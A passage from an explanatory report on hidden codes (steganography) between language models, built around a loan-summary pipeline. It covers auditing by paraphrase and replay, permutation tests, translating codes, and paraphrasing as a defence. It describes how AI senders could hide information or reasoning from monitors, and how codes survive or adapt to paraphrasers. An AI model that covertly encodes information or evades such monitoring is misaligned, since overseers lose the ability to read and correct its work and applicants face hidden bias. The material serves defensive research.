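| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that disagree | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | (same markets) | (same markets) |

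The gap separated the markets with a code from those without one, but neither monitor did. The monitor that read all the messages flagged nearly every innocent market, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. The monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages flagged no markets. Even a better monitor could not have used that seller's messages to tell the code markets from the joint-reward markets with neutral messages, because the script drew them from the same distribution in both.

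The result shows that the test can detect a strong code. The partner had been told the code and followed it in 35 of 36 hours of a preliminary check, and nearly every paraphrase changed the first letter. A code that a sender learned by trial and error with a fixed receiver would probably have much weaker effects. The test also misses codes carried by a message's meaning.

### A copy of a fixed receiver is the wrong comparison

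In these markets, the partner and outsider reacted differently because only the partner had the private instructions. If a fixed receiver never got private instructions, its sensitivity to a code is entirely in its weights, which a fresh copy shares. Given the same prompt, the two have the same probabilities for every action, so the partner–outsider gap is zero even if the sender has learned a code that works on both. Denamganaï notes that shared weights could shrink the gap and suggests adding an outsider from another provider.

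In the two-word example, suppose a paraphraser that never sees the coin writes "employment" half the time and "job" half the time. The receiver approves 62% of the time after "employment" and 38% of the time after "job", so after rewording it approves 50% of the time. Its sensitivity to wording is therefore 0.12 for either original word. The table shows the results for different outsiders.

| Outsider | Receiver's change | Outsider's change | Gap |
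|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the receiver | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| A model that approves 56% after "employment" and 44% after "job" | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A model indifferent to the two words | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The second row shows that comparing the receiver with another model is not enough either. The other model also responds to part of the code, so that part is public and the gap leaves it out. The investigator should therefore look first at the receiver's own change under rewording, which is 0.12 in every row, and then use comparisons with other models to see how private the sensitivity is.

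If the investigator already knows that the receiver approves 50% of the time after rewording, it takes about 134 replays of the original sentence to distinguish its 62% approval rate from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the investigator also has to estimate the rate after rewording, the test takes about 270 replays of each version. Directly swapping "employment" for "job" reduces this to about 70 of each, because a general paraphraser often puts the original word back, which makes the difference in approval rates smaller.

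To find out whether the sender exploits the receiver's sensitivity, the investigator has to separate the messages by payload. Let a be the approval rate after the original messages and a′ the rate after rewording. The effect of the code is

(a_heads − a′_heads) − (a_tails − a′_tails) = (0.62 − 0.50) − (0.38 − 0.50) = 0.24.

Averaging over all messages would hide this, because the code raises approvals on heads as much as it lowers them on tails. If the sender chose its words at random, the expected effect would be zero, even with the same receiver. In the loan pipeline, the same calculation measures how much of the difference between Welsh and English acceptance rates depends on wording. Differences in the applicants' finances largely cancel out, as long as the paraphrase preserves them.

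### Carrying out the audit

An audit has five steps: log, reword, replay, compare and interpret.

The log should contain each message, its payload, the exact prompt the receiver got, the receiver's settings and its decision. Leaving out part of the prompt can hide a code. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a hidden bit that shows only whether the right answer matches another piece of information, such as a flag in the receiver's prompt. The bit reveals the answer to a receiver that has the flag, but if the replay omits the flag, the bit is useless and the gap is zero. The investigator must also be able to observe the receiver's decision without real consequences, so replayed loan decisions must not reach applicants. The audit will miss any effect on behaviour that appears only after the test has ended.

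Next, the investigator rewords the messages. A general paraphrase can reveal a code that nobody has thought of, while a specific swap, such as "job" for "employment", is a stronger test for a code already suspected. The paraphraser must not see the payload. Denamganaï required in advance that at least 90% of paraphrases keep the meaning and at least 80% change the first letter. But the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, and in a preliminary check it recognised only 81% of 16 pairs that had the same meaning. It would be safer to use a different model as judge and have a person check a sample.

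A lender that controls the sender can test for a code in the meaning channel, which rewording cannot reveal. It can give the sender two applications that differ only in nationality, then send both summaries to the receiver. Any consistent difference in decisions shows that nationality affects the outcome through the summary, whether by wording, tone or choice of facts. If the difference remains after both summaries are paraphrased, the code probably uses the meaning channel, or the paraphraser has failed to remove the wording that carries it.

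The investigator sends the original and reworded messages to the receiver, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. Sending the original again shows whether the test reproduces the receiver's normal behaviour. In Denamganaï's markets, the most frequent replayed action matched the logged one in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. If the receiver outputs probabilities, one query per version is enough. If it outputs only an answer, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information, so the investigator needs many different messages.

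Small samples make it hard to measure a weak code by distances between distributions. Two sets of five replies from a receiver that approves half the time will differ by about 0.25 on average by chance. Denamganaï corrects for this by subtracting the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message. That keeps a more random receiver from looking more sensitive, but with five replies per version, the corrected figure for the two-word receiver would average about 0.02 instead of 0.12. The method worked in the markets because the code there had a large effect. For a weak code, an investigator who suspects a particular payload should use the difference in approval rates by payload, which does not have this bias.

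The comparison should include messages the sender produced before training. If those messages have the same effect, training on the receiver's decisions did not create it, although it may still harm applicants. The investigator should also plant a code of known strength by editing some messages by hand, for example by making the tone doubtful for half the applicants. If the audit misses the planted code, its failure to find another one is only weak evidence that none exists.

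### Testing the logs by shuffling

An investigator can use a permutation test to look for a relationship in the logs without replaying any messages. They measure how closely two things are related, then shuffle one of them many times to see how often chance produces an equally close relationship. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether players' choices depended on messages made only of numbers.

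The researchers had pairs of copies of a language model play four simple games in which each player either cooperated or didn't. Before choosing, the players exchanged lists of ten numbers. In one condition the models were told to send each other a message, in another they were told to write random numbers, and in a third a program supplied random numbers. The researchers calculated the mutual information between a player's choice and the most frequent number in the list it received. They then shuffled the messages among runs 300 times. The table shows how many combinations of model, game, assigned personalities and number format had a significant relationship at the 5% level.

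| Source of the numbers | One-shot games | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Models told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Models told to write random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone should produce about three significant results in each cell. The researchers conclude that players respond to numbers written by models but not to random noise. They do not claim that the players shared a code. In 18 runs of one game, the GPT-4o players had an identical exchange, with the cooperative player sending only fours and the selfish one only threes. The cooperative player then cooperated in nine of those runs.

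The one-shot results may also overstate how much players responded to their partners. The second player saw the first player's list before writing its own, and both lists were visible when the players chose. The first player's list could therefore have influenced both that player's choice and the reply, so the two could be correlated even if the player ignored the reply. Computer-generated lists would not produce this correlation because they were independent of each other. Replaying the game with only the received list changed would show whether players responded to it.

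In the loan pipeline, a useful test would look for a relationship between nationality and wording, rather than between summaries and decisions, since the receiver is supposed to use the summaries. The investigator would group applicants with similar finances, count how often each word appears for each nationality, and then shuffle nationality within the groups. In the two-word example, suppose ten rounds contain five heads and five tails, and the words match the coin every time. Only one of the 252 ways to arrange the heads and tails would produce that match.

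If the investigator tests 200 unrelated word choices at the 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance. One solution is to look for suspicious words in half of the logs and test only those words in the other half. A word that passes shows a regularity in the sender's writing, but it can be part of a code only if the receiver also responds to it, which the replay tests.

### Working out what a code means

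Having found a code, the investigator still has to explain it in plain language. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, developed a method for small neural networks that had learned to communicate by exchanging lists of numbers. They treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z and a listener who already knows x_b, the belief that the speaker's situation is x_a is

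β(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b),

where p(z | x_a) is how often the speaker sends z in that situation. The quality of a translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = average of D(β(z) ‖ β(z′)),

taken over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

In the two-word example, someone who knows the sender's habits becomes certain of heads after reading "employment", so the translation is "heads". A sender held back by a KL penalty might use the matching word only 91.7% of the time. "Heads" would then be a bad translation because it rules out tails, while "heads, nine times in ten" would diverge from the reader's belief by only about 0.002 nats. An investigator can estimate this reader's beliefs by counting how often each payload goes with each wording in the logs. For loans, the count should compare applicants with similar finances,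 because otherwise a word that describes a high income might seem to mean "Welsh".

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on a driving game in which two cars that could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A simulated human listener read translations of one car's messages and guessed which of two situations the car was in. It was right 57% of the time with the method's belief-based translations, 45% with translations from a more conventional method, 50% with random ones, and 77% with messages written by people. The method therefore recovered only a little of the meaning in this harder game, though it did much better in games about colours and birds. It chose translations from phrases that people had already used in the same game, so an investigator would have to supply suitable candidates.

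The researchers considered defining meaning by the listener's behaviour instead, but rejected this because it could give people false beliefs about what the speaker knew. In their example, one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another has only the words "few" and "many" to describe a shape's number of sides. The listener must choose which lever to pull based on the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about the shape, but translating it as "few" leads the listener to pull the right lever.

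Both translations are useful for a fixed receiver. If the summariser uses a doubtful tone mainly for English applicants, the translation based on beliefs is "this applicant is probably English", which shows the lender what information the sender is passing on. The translation based on behaviour is "reject", which shows how the tone affects the receiver. Andreas and colleagues also prove that the listener loses little reward when a translation has a low q, but their proof assumes a listener that chooses the best action given its beliefs. A frozen receiver may have no belief about nationality.

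The investigator can check the behavioural translation with another replay. This time, the investigator rewrites the doubtful summaries in a neutral tone and adds an explicit recommendation to reject. If the receiver accepts about as many applicants as it did with the original summaries, the doubtful tone has roughly the same effect as the recommendation.

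## What paraphrasing removes and what it costs

A developer can use a paraphraser as a permanent defence as well as a test, by placing it between the sender and the receiver. In the loan pipeline, a third model would rewrite every summary before it reached the deciding model. This would work only against codes in the wording, and it can change decisions about applicants whose summaries never contained a code.

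### The ideal paraphraser

Denamganaï's ideal paraphraser preserves a message's meaning and has no access to the payload. Its output must also depend only on that meaning, so it must treat two messages that mean the same thing identically, even if their wording differs.

Let X be the payload, M the message, S its meaning and M′ the paraphrase, all within a given context. Since a message has only one meaning in its context, the information it carries about the payload splits exactly into two parts:

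I(X; M) = I(X; S) + I(X; M | S).

The first part is the meaning channel. The second is the wording channel, which is what the message reveals about the payload to someone who already knows what it says. The paraphraser works from S alone, so M′ cannot carry more information about the payload than S does. It can't carry less either, because a reader can recover S from M′. Therefore

I(X; M′) = I(X; S).

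An ideal paraphrase removes all the information in the wording channel and keeps all the information in the meaning channel. In the two-word example, "employment" and "job" mean the same thing, so the choice between them carries its 1 bit about the coin entirely through wording. An ideal paraphrase removes that bit, and the sender's success rate falls from 62% to 50%. The full bit would survive if the sender instead mentioned the missing credit history only when the coin landed tails.

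Denamganaï also notes that the meaning channel can carry no more information than the entropy of S, which measures how much the sender's choice of content varies. A fixed form would lower this limit by giving the sender less choice about what to say.

### Six codes and two paraphrasers

In practice, paraphrasers are usually language models prompted to rewrite text. Anwar and colleagues tested two of them on the six nationality codes whose steganographic gaps they had measured. Two codes relied on formatting, two on words or grammar, and two on the claims made in the summary. Formatting belongs to the wording channel because it changes a summary's appearance but not its content.

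The researchers taught Qwen3-30B-A3B these codes rather than waiting for them to emerge during training. They fine-tuned it both to write coded summaries and to make decisions from them. The stored answers depended on nationality, as in the original loan experiment. Before paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision in every case with all six codes.

The researchers used the original Qwen model, without the fine-tuning, for both mild and aggressive paraphrasing. For the mild version, they told it to keep every detail and standardise the style. For the aggressive version, they told it to disrupt formatting, word choice, sentence structure and unusual characters while preserving the meaning. Each paraphraser rewrote 1,000 new summaries per code. The researchers also had the original model compare 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases and judge whether paraphrasing had made the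 content worse.

| Code | Correct decisions, mild | Correct decisions, aggressive | Damaged content, mild | Damaged content, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first | 100% | 61% | 2% | 12% |
| Formatting, second | 96% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| Wording, first | 84% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Wording, second | 50% | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Meaning, first | 100% | 95% | 3% | 19% |
| Meaning, second | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% |

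The mild paraphraser reduced decoding to guessing for only one of the six codes. The aggressive one weakened all four formatting and wording codes but barely affected the meaning codes, even though more than two thirds of the word pairs in its output were new. The aggressive paraphraser damaged the content of 16% of summaries overall, compared with 3% for the mild one.

The aggressive paraphraser did not fully remove the first wording code. Only 38% of decisions were correct, but reversing every decision would give 62% correct, so the paraphrases still contained some information about nationality. In a working pipeline, a result like this would mean that the code now favoured the other group. A lender should therefore check that the difference between the groups has gone, not just that decisions match the code less often.

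The steganographic gap followed a similar pattern. Under the aggressive paraphraser, it went from 48 to 42 percentage points for one meaning code and from 28 to 30 for the other. For the two wording codes, it fell to −32 and −21 points, probably because the fine-tuned model had learned to rely on the code and did poorly without it, while the comparison model still used the applicants' finances. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that the pipeline has recovered, because its receiver may now be making bad decisions.

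### How paraphrasing skewed the loan decisions

To measure the damage from paraphrasing separately from its effect on the codes, Anwar and colleagues used the comparison model, which had seen only ordinary summaries. They gave it 2,000 uncoded summaries, both before and after paraphrasing.

| Summaries | All decisions correct | Correct when the stored answer was "accept" | Correct when the stored answer was "reject" |
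|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only three points under the aggressive paraphraser, but the model shifted towards accepting applicants. It accepted 41% of the applicants it should have rejected, up from 33%. If half the stored answers were "accept", its overall acceptance rate would have risen from 52% to 57.5%.

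The researchers found several kinds of error in the damaged summaries. The paraphraser turned an exact figure such as $11,457 into "more than $11,000", or left it out. It described annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, which made them twelve times too high. It changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half" and "full-time" to "permanent". It also added claims to some summaries that were not in the original. The researchers attribute the shift towards acceptance to vague wording and lost details, because high expenses and negative cash flow are the main reasons to reject an applicant.

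These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail against a code that a sender found by itself. Anwar and colleagues expect that codes from reinforcement learning may be noisier and easier to disrupt. But a real sender might combine several codes, while each of these summaries carried only one. The estimates of damage are also uncertain, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and judged them.

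### A paraphraser that translates the code

A paraphraser can shrink the steganographic gap by making a message less useful to the receiver or more useful to a reader who doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do the second, by rewording the reasoning that the model in the coin-tracking task had written with four codewords. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it whenever the receiver's answer changed. For comparison, they trained another paraphraser to preserve the answers and do well at the task, without rewarding it for shrinking the gap.

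Only the paraphraser rewarded for a small gap made the reasoning much more useful to the comparison model while keeping it useful to the receiver, and it nearly eliminated the gap.

This approach suits a monitor that needs to read what the sender is telling the receiver. It would not help a lender who wants nationality to have no influence, because the training penalises the paraphraser for changing the receiver's decisions, including the biased ones. A public code provides no training signal because it produces no gap. The paraphraser could also help the comparison model by adding the correct answer to the text instead of translating the code, so a developer should read its output.

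Like the earlier coin experiment, this one did not include a separate fixed receiver.

### Paraphrase and distill

A reasoning model reads its own earlier text as it works, so it could hide information there for itself. Paraphrasing that text while the model works would be a natural test, but unfamiliar text might distract the model even if it used no code. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, saw performance fall just from dividing the model's written reasoning, or scratchpad, into marked chunks. He therefore trained fresh copies of a model to write in the paraphrased style from the start, in four steps:

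1. Collect 10,000 correct scratchpads on mathematical problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, and fine-tune one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on mathematical problems.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's output. A copy distilled from paraphrased scratchpads was about as accurate as one distilled from the originals. If the originals had relied on a code that paraphrasing destroyed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. Copies that learned to answer with an empty scratchpad, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the model did need its written reasoning. Accuracy was slightly lower when Claude paraphrased the scratchpads in separate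 chunks, which made their style less consistent.

Anthropic has since used the check on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a version of it that used 11,000 mathematical transcripts and a new prompt that led the paraphraser to copy fewer long passages. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 9,000 transcripts and the same paraphraser. In both cases the two copies performed very similarly. The scratchpads came from versions of the models saved after most of the reinforcement learning but before training had finished, and Anthropic expects any code would have emerged gradually.

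Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no heading for this check in its contents list, though Anthropic may still use it. The card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Why equal performance is ambiguous

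Anthropic concludes that the information lost in paraphrasing contributed little to performance, which follows fairly directly from the results. It also concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the models use on mathematical tasks, but this requires the further assumption that no hidden information survives paraphrasing.

Anwar and colleagues point out that equal performance has at least three possible explanations. There may have been no code, the code may have survived paraphrasing, or neither copy may have learned to use it from the examples. Worse performance after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed a code, damaged ordinary reasoning, or produced text that is harder to learn from.

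Roger tried to put a limit on what could have gone unnoticed. If paraphrasing destroys a share s of a code's benefit, and the copy trained on paraphrases scores g points lower, the code can have contributed about

g / s

points. From reading the paraphrases, Roger thought it safe to assume that s was at least 20%. That gave a limit of about 7 points, which implies a difference of roughly 1.4 points between the copies. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. Roger said that a difference of 5 points on a future model would be very concerning, and by the same formula it would allow a contribution of up to 25. He also acknowledged that the calculation is rough, because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the benefit.

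The six-code experiment suggests that 20% is not a safe assumption. With the mild prompt, adapted from Roger's, the share of a code's advantage over guessing that paraphrasing removed (s) was 0% and 8% for the formatting codes, 32% and 100% for the wording codes, and 0% for both meaning codes. The formula gives no limit when s is zero. These codes were taught, and loan summaries are not mathematical reasoning, so the results are not evidence that Claude's scratchpads hid anything. But they do show that s has to be measured for each kind of code.

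Researchers can replay paraphrases to a fixed receiver without distillation, so they don't have to ask whether a new model learned the code. This test doesn't show whether the code survived or whether paraphrasing damaged the content, and the receiver may also react to an unfamiliar style.

### Paraphrasing at deployment or during training

Paraphrasing can severely restrict a sender with a long secret, but it may not stop a one-bit message. According to Denamganaï, a 2023 study by Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing limited the codes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A 200-word loan summary is slightly more than a kilobyte and nationality takes only one bit, so the summary could still carry it. The estimate also applied only to those codes. Denamganaï cites later work by Mathew and colleagues in which one-bit strategies, optimised against paraphrasers, still succeeded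 more than 90% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

A sender can optimise against a paraphraser if the paraphraser is present during training. Let P(m′ | m) be the probability that it turns message m into m′, and let ρ(a | m′) again be the probability that the receiver then takes action a. The sender in effect faces a receiver with the rule

ρ′(a | m) = Σ P(m′ | m) ρ(a | m′),

where the sum runs over all possible paraphrases. If the paraphraser doesn't change either, the two models together act as one new fixed receiver. With an ideal paraphraser, this combined receiver responds only to meaning, so the training program has no reason to reward a wording code. With a real one, the sender can exploit any sensitivity to wording that remains.

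Suppose that in the two-word example the paraphraser keeps the original word 75% of the time and replaces it with the other word the rest of the time. The gap between the receiver's approval rates then shrinks from 24 points to 12. The table shows the results with a KL penalty of weight 0.1.

| Where the paraphraser operates | Sender's probability of writing the matching word | Success rate after any paraphrasing |
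|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.7% | 60.0% |
| Only at deployment | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| During training and at deployment | 76.9% | 53.2% |

A paraphraser used only at deployment weakens a code the sender has already learned. Using it during training as well reduces the sender's incentive to learn the code, so the sender learns less of it.

But training also lets the sender adapt. Suppose a paraphraser always swaps "employment" and "job". If the lender added it only at deployment, it would reverse the code, and the success rate would fall to 38%. If the lender also used it throughout training, the sender would learn to use the words the other way round, and the success rate would be 62% again. A commenter on Roger's post raises the same concern about paraphrasers that consistently replace one form with another. Roger hoped that standardising the text, or choosing among forms at random, would break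 the link between the sender's word choice and the wording the receiver sees, and he thought his paraphraser did a fair amount of both.

A sender might also learn to influence the paraphraser, which is another fixed model that reads the sender's messages. If the paraphraser described applicants more warmly after reading "steady" than after reading "stable", it would turn a difference in wording into a difference in meaning, and the deciding model would respond to the warmer description.

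Paraphrasing does little to reduce the reward for a meaning code, whether or not it happens during training. As wording codes become less useful, the remaining codes should therefore rely more on the choice of facts and claims. For example, suppose that a remark about missing documents changes the receiver's approval rate by 20 points, while the two words change it by 24 points without a paraphraser. With the paraphraser that halves their effect, the words change the rate by only 12 points, so the sender gains more from the remark. The sender could use both, but training would probably find the more valuable one first.

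This prediction follows from the incentives, but no experiment described here has tested it by training the same sender with and without a paraphraser. The six-code results show that meaning codes survive paraphrasing, and the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a sender can find a tone code without help. Neither shows that a paraphraser makes a sender more likely to use a meaning code. Roger and a commenter discussed training a model to reason while another model paraphrased its work, but only as a proposal.

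A developer who paraphrases during training should therefore hold out a second paraphraser from training, just as one holds out a receiver. If a wording code survives the first paraphraser but not the second, the sender has probably adapted to how the first one rewords text. A meaning code should survive both, so the developer also needs to compare summaries of applicants who differ only in nationality.

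### Choosing a paraphraser

Before relying on a paraphraser, a developer should test it on planted codes and on clean text.

The planted codes should include some carried by formatting, some by wording and some by meaning, and they should all work on the actual receiver. For each code, the developer measures how much the receiver's decisions differ by payload before and after paraphrasing. If the difference in acceptance rates between Welsh and English applicants falls from 24 points to 6, the paraphraser has removed three quarters of that code's effect. Averaging over the codes would be misleading, since a paraphraser can remove one completely and leave another untouched. The meaning codes also help check whether the paraphraser preserves content, because if it appears to remove them, it has probably changed what the text says.

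On clean text, the developer should check wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because the aggressive paraphraser's overall accuracy hid a large change in one of them. The number of pairs checked for damaged content also matters. For one code under the mild paraphraser, none of the 100 pairs checked had damage, but the true damage rate could still be about 3%.

Some damage is easy to prevent. A program can check that every number in the original also appears in the paraphrase. This would catch a figure replaced by "more than $11,000", but not annual expenses relabeled as monthly. A safer method would be to copy income, expenses and loan amount from the application into fixed fields for the receiver, and paraphrase only the remaining prose. The sender would then have no control over how those figures reached the receiver, and the paraphraser could not alter them.

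The developer should report the results for both kinds of text together. In the Qwen experiment, for example, the aggressive paraphraser removed 78% of the first formatting code's advantage over guessing and damaged 12% of those summaries. A lender could weigh those figures against each other and might reasonably decide that a 12% damage rate is too high for loan decisions.
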